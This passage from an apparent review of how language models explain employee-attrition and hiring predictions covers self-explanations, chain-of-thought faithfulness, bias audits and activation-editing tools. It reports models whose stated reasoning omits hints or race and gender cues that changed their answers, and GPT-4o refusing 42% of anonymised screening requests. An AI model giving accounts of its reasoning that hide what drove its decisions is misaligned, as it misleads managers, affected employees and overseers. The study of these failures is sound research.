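The models' weakness limits the comparison with LightGBM. Two of the four did worse than random guessing on licence expiry, and none had learned from the datasets' outcomes as LightGBM had, so there was little reason to expect their directions to agree. Fine-tuning would probably bring a language model closer to a conventional one. Chaudhary and colleagues found a 0.65 correlation between their fine-tuned model and XGBoost, which fits this, though they compared feature importance rather than direction. They did not ask their model for reasons, so their study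 doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes the directions a model states more accurate. Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations of individual predictions on seven datasets, including one on attrition, reached a more favourable result.

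## The language model's own account of its prediction

When asked why it predicts that an employee will leave, a language model usually writes a fluent answer, called a self-explanation. This takes one query instead of the hundreds that SHAP needs, and a manager can ask follow-up questions. How the explanation relates to the prediction depends partly on when the model writes it.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. For the example employee, it might read, "Overtime and low satisfaction suggest burnout, and two years is too short to build loyalty, so yes." A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer. It may also have no influence, if the model would have answered "yes" regardless of what it wrote first.

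An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The model writes the explanation by continuing a text that already contains "yes", and it could justify a "yes" that someone else had typed. The explanation may still be accurate if the information inside the model that produced the answer also shapes the explanation.

A model can also produce general statements that aren't about a particular employee, such as "overtime matters most, followed by satisfaction". These are more like a list of coefficients than a SHAP value. AlMarri and colleagues checked such statements against SHAP.

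### A model trained only to answer

When developers fine-tune a model on outcomes alone, as Ma and colleagues did, they train it only to assign a higher probability to the correct "yes" or "no". This doesn't train the model to give reasons, so its ability to write them comes from its earlier training on other text.

Fine-tuning can therefore change the model's predictions without changing the reasons it gives for them. Suppose that people at one company tend to resign just after five years, when their share options vest. Fine-tuning could teach the model to give a high score at five years. If a manager then asks why, the model may write about workload and pay, because those are the usual reasons in its pretraining text.

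Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace mismatches between a language model's explanations and its actual behaviour to how developers train it. Standard methods score each response separately, so nothing rewards a model for describing its own behaviour correctly. If a model correctly predicts that an employee will leave based on tenure but later cites overtime, training on outcomes rewards the prediction and does not penalise the false explanation.

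Asking a model to explain its prediction can also change the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which asking for an explanation made predictions less accurate. The request is part of the model's input, like the order of the columns. If the model was fine-tuned on one-word answers, the request also makes the input unlike any of its training examples.

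A chain of thought causes a further problem for risk scores. If c is a chain that the model might write, the overall risk is

P(yes | record) = Σ P(c | record) × P(yes | record, c)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Once the model has written one that concludes the employee will leave, the probability of "yes" may be close to 100%, even if half of the chains it could have written conclude the opposite. An employer would have to generate many chains for each employee, average the results and check the calibration again.

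The simplest solution is to get the score first, in exactly the format used in training, and then ask for reasons in a separate message. This leaves the score unchanged, but the model then always gives its reasons after the fact.

### Can a fine-tuned model report its own weights?

The closest test of whether a fine-tuned model can state something like its own coefficients comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The two options always differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character chose the option o with the higher score

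ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where ω is the weight and o the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and fitted a logistic regression to those choices to find the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

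| Correlation with the weights the model was using | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models' accuracy did not come from common sense. The random weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so general knowledge about condos did not help. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversations where they reported the weights.

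For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had taught them. With 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the improvement may come from learning what answers usually look like, for instance that negative weights are common, but that alone would not be enough to identify which weights are negative.

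A correlation of 0.54 is still too low for explaining decisions about individuals. If the weights followed a normal distribution, the model would get the direction wrong for about a third of the attributes at 0.54 and about a quarter at 0.74. The models may be slightly more accurate than these figures, because the researchers estimated each character's weights from only 50 new choices, and noise in those estimates lowers the correlation. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

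The models made consumer choices rather than predicting resignations. Each choice depended on a simple sum of five unrelated attributes, whereas an attrition model may use 30 overlapping features and respond to some of them nonlinearly. Because the features overlap, there might also be no single correct set of weights to report.

An employer could repeat the experiment on its own fine-tuned model by fitting a regression to the model's scores and comparing the coefficients with the weights the model reports. It should also ask the original model, before fine-tuning, to report weights. Common sense predicts resignations better than it predicts random preferences, so a model could correctly report that overtime raises its scores without any knowledge of itself. If the original model's reports match the fine-tuned model's coefficients equally well, fine-tuning has not made the reports more accurate.

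### Do the reasons help a reader predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues' test applies to a model's explanation of a single prediction. It measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. The model reads a record describing a person, gives an answer and explains it. The researchers then pick a second record from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. A reader sees both records and the model's answer to the first, then guesses the model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.

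If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that readers achieve when they see the explanations. For GPT-5.2, readers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%. Explanations that made readers right every time would score 100%, and ones that made no difference would score zero. A negative score would mean that the explanations made readers less accurate.

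Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets, with five language models as the readers. The gain was positive for every model, from 11% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Among the proprietary models, larger models did not consistently give better explanations of their own predictions.

Explanations helped the strongest readers less. The top two were right about 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained only about 5 points with them, which is 23% to 24% of the possible improvement. The other three gained 11 to 12 points, or about a third of the possible improvement. Part of the help was simply that readers less often expected a change that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, they made this mistake in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it.

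Explanations might help simply because they contain sensible remarks about the case. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
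| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every model family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge.

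This matters for fine-tuned models, which the study did not include. Its models answered from a prompt, without training on the datasets, and probably relied on similar general beliefs about illness, income or jobs. A model fine-tuned on one company's records may use patterns that no other model shares, such as the jump in resignations at five years, in which case another model's explanation would help less. The fine-tuned model's own explanation would be better only if it reported what fine-tuning had changed.

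All five readers guessed wrong for about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The count includes cases in which the readers would have been wrong anyway, so it may overstate the harm. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. A reader who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for readers who saw its explanations.

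### The attrition results

One of the seven datasets was the IBM attrition file, reduced to 11 features, which included age, salary band, tenure band and overtime but not job satisfaction. The average gain across models ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Attrition fell in between, though the smallest model's gain on it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The clearest example is a married woman in her thirties in an entry-level sales job, with a low salary and no more than two years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation gave her very short tenure as the strongest risk, while Claude's cited the combination of a low salary and a junior post for someone of her age and education.

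In the second record, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to "no" and Claude did not. All five readers predicted both results correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations. The difference matters to a manager because one explanation suggests that the risk will fall with time and the other that it will last until her pay or position improves.

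Other explanations are harder to use. In one that the researchers print in full, a model predicts that a woman with three to five years at the company will stay. The explanation first describes her tenure as a risk, because she now has marketable experience, and then as reassuring, because she has passed the riskiest early period. A reader can't tell whether a longer tenure would make the model more or less likely to predict that she will stay.

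On the attrition data, the features that most often changed a model's answer also tended to be those whose changes misled readers. The diabetes data showed almost no such pattern. Explanations of attrition predictions may therefore be least reliable about the features that most affect those predictions.

The predictions were poor. The models classified between 34% and 62% of the attrition records correctly, and 15 of the 18 were right less than half the time. The researchers' prompt did not mention how rare departures are, which may have led the models to predict too many. The models' explanations could still be fairly faithful. Fine-tuning would probably improve the predictions, but these results don't show whether the explanations would improve too.

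### What fine-tuning does to written reasoning

Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning could make reasoning less faithful. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions. Except in mathematics, the training examples contained only answers, as they would for a typical attrition model.

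They then cut each chain of thought short after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and made the model answer at once. If the answer was the same as with the full chain, the missing steps had probably not influenced it. In a second test they replaced the later steps with dots, and in a third they reworded those steps to see whether the answer depended on the exact phrasing.

Fine-tuning the Llama model on medical or common-sense questions generally made its answers depend less on its reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning itself broke down altogether. When asked about a patient with a painful eye, the original model discussed the patient's contact lenses and the likely infections, though it chose a wrong answer. A fine-tuned version repeated almost the same sentence at each step, saying that pain and blurry vision were a serious condition.

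Fine-tuning had little effect on faithfulness in the two GPT models. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to the models' size, which may let them learn a task with smaller changes to their weights. GPT-4's faithfulness also had less room to fall, since its answers depended little on its reasoning even before fine-tuning. These tests measure whether the reasoning influences the answer, so an accurate explanation would still fail them if the answer did not depend on it.

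All three models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Mayne and colleagues measured the simulatability gain at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage. The gain was flat or falling while the model learned from general text. It then rose as the developers trained the model to act as an assistant and solve problems, reaching 34% in the last version of the larger model. But the gain fell when the developers fine-tuned one branch on direct replies without extended reasoning. This is a milder form of what Lobo and colleagues found, although the replies used to train Olmo 3 covered general requests and were not just "yes" or "no".

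The kind of fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more than whether a model is fine-tuned at all. Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' reports by training on accurate ones, and Pres and colleagues propose making this a standard part of training. Alongside the usual objective, developers would reward a model when its description of itself matches its behaviour. For an attrition model, the software could change the feature cited as decisive in an explanation, run the model again and reward the model if its prediction changes.

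The model could earn such a reward by changing its predictions to fit its explanations, which might make the predictions less accurate. It could also learn to give bland responses that avoid contradiction. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this second risk and would therefore keep rewarding correct answers at the same time.

### Asking what would change the prediction

A manager may care less about why the example employee scored high than about what would lower the score. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models answer the second question badly. It shares two researchers with the 2026 study.

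They gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as whether someone's age and education implied an income above $50,000. Each model made a prediction and then edited the record so that it would have predicted the opposite. The researchers ran the edited record through the same model in a new conversation to see whether the prediction really changed. Because they had also collected the model's prediction for every possible record, they knew the smallest edit that would have worked. They measured an edit's excess distance as

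d(original, model's edit) − d(original, smallest edit that works)

where d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the dataset.

With no further instructions, the models usually changed the prediction but altered the inputs much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction every time, with an average excess of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. For the example employee, the equivalent would be to suggest no overtime, perfect satisfaction and thirty years at the company. That would lower the score, but the manager would not learn which change was necessary.

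When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models' edits were often too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the edits were the smallest that would work. Too small an edit is the worse failure for a manager, who might raise an employee's satisfaction from 1 to 2 on the model's advice and find that the prediction is still "leave".

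Nearly all of one Llama model's unsuccessful edits failed under each of 50 rewordings of the task, so unstable predictions did not explain the failures. Poor distance measurement did not explain them either, since the reasoning models could measure distances almost perfectly. But in 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, the model never addressed what it would itself predict for the edited record, and wrote as though another model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

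This does not contradict the favourable results from 2026. A model's reasons can help a reader guess its answers correctly more often without showing exactly where "leave" turns into "stay". The earlier study also used older models, and newer ones may do better.

An employer doesn't need to rely on the model's guess, because it can edit the record and run the model again. There are only 328 combinations of overtime, the four possible satisfaction ratings and 0 to 40 years at the company. With 30 features, the employer could not try every combination, but it could test every change to one feature and the most realistic changes to two at once. It could also leave out edits that no manager can make, such as changing an employee's age.

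### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Researchers have also tested chains of thought by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 40% to 90%. A model's training and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

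An attrition record could contain a similar hint, such as a manager's remark that the employee "is obviously on the way out". If the remark raises the score and the explanation mentions only overtime, the manager may take the prediction as independent confirmation of what they already believed. User suggestions were among the hints models acknowledged least often, at 54%.

In Young's study, a keyword count found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that the explanations in Qwen models' final answers helped readers more than the chains of thought did. But those chains were more than five times as long as the explanations, which made the useful reasons harder to find. An employer that can obtain both should keep both, because a short explanation may be the better guide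 to the main reasons, and the full chain is the better place to look for an influence that the explanation omits.

The exact rates are uncertain, since Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying acknowledgements gave results up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length reasoned more faithfully in that study, though not perfectly.

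### Reports or arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are highly plausible but "questionably faithful". One of their arguments is that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, since it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The experiment on random weights is evidence against the claim that models have no such access at all, because the models reported numbers they could not have found in their training data or guessed from general knowledge.

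Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on choices may have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect. The mechanism matters less to an employer than the accuracy of the reports, but a side effect of one kind of training might not appear after another.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that alter the input, because a language model's answer can change with punctuation or from one run to the next. Even an accurate explanation could therefore fail a test. As with SHAP, repeating each test with several wordings would reduce this problem.

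They recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate rather than as a report on the model. If the model mentions burnout, a manager could ask the example employee about their workload, which would be reasonable even if overtime had not affected the score. A language model could also put the results of another method, such as SHAP, into plain words, but someone would have to check the text against the figures because the model may add causes that the figures do not support.

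The prediction test could show whether SHAP or the model's own reasons describe a fine-tuned model better. Mayne and colleagues compare their test to how SHAP and LIME approximate a model, but they did not use it to evaluate either method. An employer could show readers pairs of similar employees with the model's own explanation, a table of SHAP values, a LIME explanation or another model's explanation, then compare how much each improves the readers' predictions.

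SHAP measures the fine-tuned model directly, so it would show the jump at five years even if the model's own account left it out. A written explanation, however, can express a condition that a list of separate contributions cannot, such as "short tenure matters only because the pay is low".

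## Influences the stated reasons leave out, and looking inside the model

A model can use someone's race, sex or age without any explanation mentioning it. The kind of model affects how the characteristic enters the prediction and how easily an employer can detect its influence.

### Proxies for protected characteristics

A conventional classifier can use a protected characteristic directly, from its own column, or indirectly, through other columns called proxies. The IBM file has columns for age, gender and marital status. If an employer deletes age, the model still has total working years, and almost nobody with thirty working years is under forty. A SHAP chart would then attribute part of the score to total working years. That would be faithful to the model, but a 58-year-old reading the chart might not realise that the score partly reflected their age.

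Because the columns form a fixed list, an analyst can test whether they reveal the deleted characteristic, usually by training a second classifier to predict it from the remaining columns. This classifier should use all of them at once, because a forest can combine several columns that reveal little individually. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the remaining columns reveal little about the characteristic. If the AUC is high, the analyst can look for the columns responsible and measure their effect on the attrition score. For example, if 40% of women and 10% of men at a company work part-time, and a logistic model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of part-timers, that column alone makes women's average log-odds 0.15 higher than men's.

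A language model can use the same proxies, but it also has knowledge from its earlier training. A forest could learn about a college's graduates only if enough of them appeared in the employer's records, whereas a language model may already associate the college with mostly Black students. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite studies in which models inferred such characteristics from writing style. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four models to identify the background that a résumé's name, affiliations and languages were meant to suggest. The models answered correctly at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. An employer that deletes names from its records still can't list every phrase that might reveal a person's background.

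### One résumé, two decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested whether such cues change language models' hiring decisions, and whether the models' written reasoning mentions them. They had the models screen 111 real information technology résumés, changing the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

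These instructions worked with simple prompts, where the gaps in interview rates were small. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, locations and text about its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared, and they consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

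Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When given a description of Meta's culture and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the models were also told to be very selective. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, which suggests they were not the main reason the models favoured Black candidates.

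Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the model's decision, but its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

One of these résumés described about twenty years of military and government IT work and an engineering degree. The model selected it for an interview under the name Tamika Williams "despite some format issues", on the grounds that the skills were transferable, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, partly for its outdated format and lack of experience at modern technology companies. A manager who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object to it.

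Some of the 63 changes may have been random, in which case no influence was missing from the stated reasoning. But random changes would help each group about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. The instructions against discrimination may also have discouraged the model from mentioning race or gender. If so, an employer that adds such an instruction could make bias harder to see without removing it.

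These were general models deciding whom to interview. A model fine-tuned to predict attrition has a different task and learns from one employer's past outcomes, so it could be biased in either direction, or its bias could be negligible. The experiment still shows that a detailed and sensible explanation is weak evidence that a protected characteristic did not affect the decision.

### Later audits disagree

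A larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested 14 models on real job postings with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in their names. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

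Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. GPT-3.5 favoured men in their test, whereas *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit, JobFair, found it biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The prompt and the résumés may therefore matter as much as the model's age.

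Average gaps can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points overall, but it gave the two names different answers in 3,643 of the pairs, or 15%. The gap implies that it favoured the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White-sounding name in about 1,460. Since Gao and colleagues turned off random sampling, most of these differences probably came from the names. They may not all be about race, because a name can also suggest a person's income or education, and the model may split an unusual name into more tokens.

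Hoffstedde and colleagues used 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, both whom to hire and what to pay. The direction of the gender gap depended on the question:

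| Audit | Question | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview? | Black candidates favoured | Women favoured, usually by less |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Phone screen? | White candidates favoured by 2.1 points | Men favoured by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Phone screen? | Black candidates favoured by 0.4 to 3.0 points, or no clear gap | Women favoured by 0.2 to 5.8 points, or no clear gap |
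| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | Not tested | Women scored 0.16 higher |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Differed between models | Men's estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hire? | Not tested | Women favoured |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Pay offer | Not tested | Most models offered women less |

The salary gap that Keita and colleagues found was not purely a response to gender, because their male versions also used words such as "decisive" and their female versions used words such as "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

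An employer can't infer from any of these audits how its own attrition model treats women or Black employees, because a model that favours women for interviews could still predict that more of them will resign. To find out, the employer would have to run matched pairs through its own model, using its own records and exact prompt.

### Finding and neutralising a direction

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence inside the model. The list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer is called an activation. A characteristic such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these lists, meaning a particular combination of the numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for the other. At each layer, they found and neutralised the directions for race and gender as follows:

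1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that signalled one group or the other, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Scaling the result to length 1 gave the direction u:

   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), u = d / |d|

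3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results:

   b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. When the model read a résumé, they moved every token's activation v to the midpoint:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The full edit subtracts one such term for race and another for gender at every layer. As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the group averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and both numbers have the same spread. The direction is then (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 2. A token with the activation (2.8, 5) becomes (2, 5), so its first number is now halfway between the group averages and its second is unchanged. In a real model, the direction combines thousands of numbers.

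Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. They tested the edit on four open-weight models. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network membership to anonymous résumés, either from historically Black Howard or Morehouse or from mostly White Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Editing the race direction, which came from separate invented scenarios, greatly reduced this gap. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and were not simply responding to its prestige or location.

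The losses in general ability were mostly small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

The effect on hiring decisions was sometimes larger. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise of 13.5 points. If half the candidates face a 12-point disadvantage because of race, raising their acceptance rate to close the gap lifts the average by only 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6, for a total of 12. So the edit probably also made the model more likely to accept any candidate. An employer that edited an attrition model would need to check its calibration again.

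The method needs open weights because it involves changing the activations while the model is running, which customers of a hosted model can't do. Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but not edit those models. A provider could apply the edit itself.

An employer using a hosted model can at least control the input. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore gender barely helped, while removing the name eliminated nearly all the difference. But GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder that replaced the name triggered its safety filter. Removing names also leaves other clues, such as colleges.

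The edits cover only the characteristics someone has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White candidates and men with women, but did not test age, disability or pregnancy, all of which could matter in a layoff.

### Translating activations into text

Other tools try to describe what an activation contains. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train an adapter for it. To examine an attrition prediction, an analyst would run the employee's record through the attrition model and save the activations from a middle layer. The analyst would then give the oracle a question, such as "Is this employee a woman?", along with a row of placeholder tokens. The software adds one saved activation v to each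 placeholder's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle then answers in words. Its training includes about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words before or after a passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with known secrets. Other researchers had fine-tuned one of these models to answer as though the user were of a particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender more accurately than earlier tools that read activations. Even an oracle with narrower training identified it correctly 91% of the time with its best settings, but only 65% of the time with the next best.

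Other secrets were harder to recover. The oracle named a hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of this kind. When Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on facts about fictional people, oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from activations for the person's name. The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrong and give answers even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

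An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. If an employee's record contains the words "gender is female", an oracle that answers "a woman" may only have recovered those words. Even if the model inferred her gender from other clues, the answer would not show that her gender affected the prediction, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

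An oracle trained on an employer's own fine-tuned attrition model may interpret that model less accurately than one trained on the original model, before fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found this pattern in a word-guessing game. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then compared oracles trained on the original model and on different copies. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

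The word was still detectable inside the failing oracles, so they seem to have learned not to report it. An oracle trained on an attrition model might also stop reporting something that was present throughout its training. The experiment used only five secret words, and the effect was much smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret. Even so, the result is a good reason to use an oracle trained on the original model, or at least to compare it with one trained on the attrition model.

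Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being asked questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. The descriptions can reveal traits that the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a readable one could still be wrong. The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out the concepts represented at a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but present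 it as preliminary.

These tools may become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey's concern is catching misbehaviour by AI systems, but an employer that relies on a model's written reasons would face the same problem. Since the tools still make frequent mistakes, an account of someone's dismissal should not rest on just one of them.

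### What a dismissed employee could learn

Suppose a company dismisses a woman partly because a fine-tuned model gave her a 60% risk of leaving, and she suspects that her sex affected the score. The simplest test is to change her name, pronouns and any gender field to a man's and run the model again. This works even with a hosted model. If the score falls to 48%, that is direct evidence that those details affected it. The model may still be inferring her sex from something else in the record, such as a comment about maternity leave, if the score stays the same.

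With an open-weight model, an investigator could use an oracle to check whether the activations indicate that the employee is a woman, then neutralise the gender direction and score her again. A lower score would suggest that the prediction depended on gender, or on something closely tied to it in the model. The investigator should make the same edit for similar male colleagues, because it might lower everyone's score, just as it raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate. Editing a few random directions would show how much the score changes under edits unrelated to gender.

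An unchanged score would not show that gender had no influence on the prediction, since the model may represent gender in ways that a single direction misses. An oracle's failure to mention gender would be even weaker evidence.

She would have to find out from her manager and the company's records whether the manager relied on the score, would have dismissed her without it, or had good grounds for dismissing her. None of these methods could establish that. She also couldn't run most of the tests herself, because the employer holds the model and the exact record it scored.

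## What HR managers make of explanations

Attrition explanations mostly go to managers and human resources (HR) staff, few of whom will rerun the model or inspect its activations. Even a faithful explanation is of little use to them unless they understand it and make better decisions because of it. Experiments that measure understanding, trust and decision quality separately often find that explanations raise trust without improving decisions.

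### Understanding a recruiting dashboard

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, rebuilt part of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants and used it to test 410 HR managers in Germany. The original dashboard gave its top applicant an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and did not explain why. Every manager judged this version first, and then one of three versions with an added explanation. One listed the features that had influenced the ranking, another gave "what if" counterfactuals, and the third summarised the model's general ranking criteria.

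The managers rated each version on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, from about 3. The managers also judged five statements about what the dashboard showed, for example that the second-placed applicant had more suitable skills. They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so someone guessing would get about 1.7 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, grouped by how well the managers said they understood AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

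| Explanation added | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
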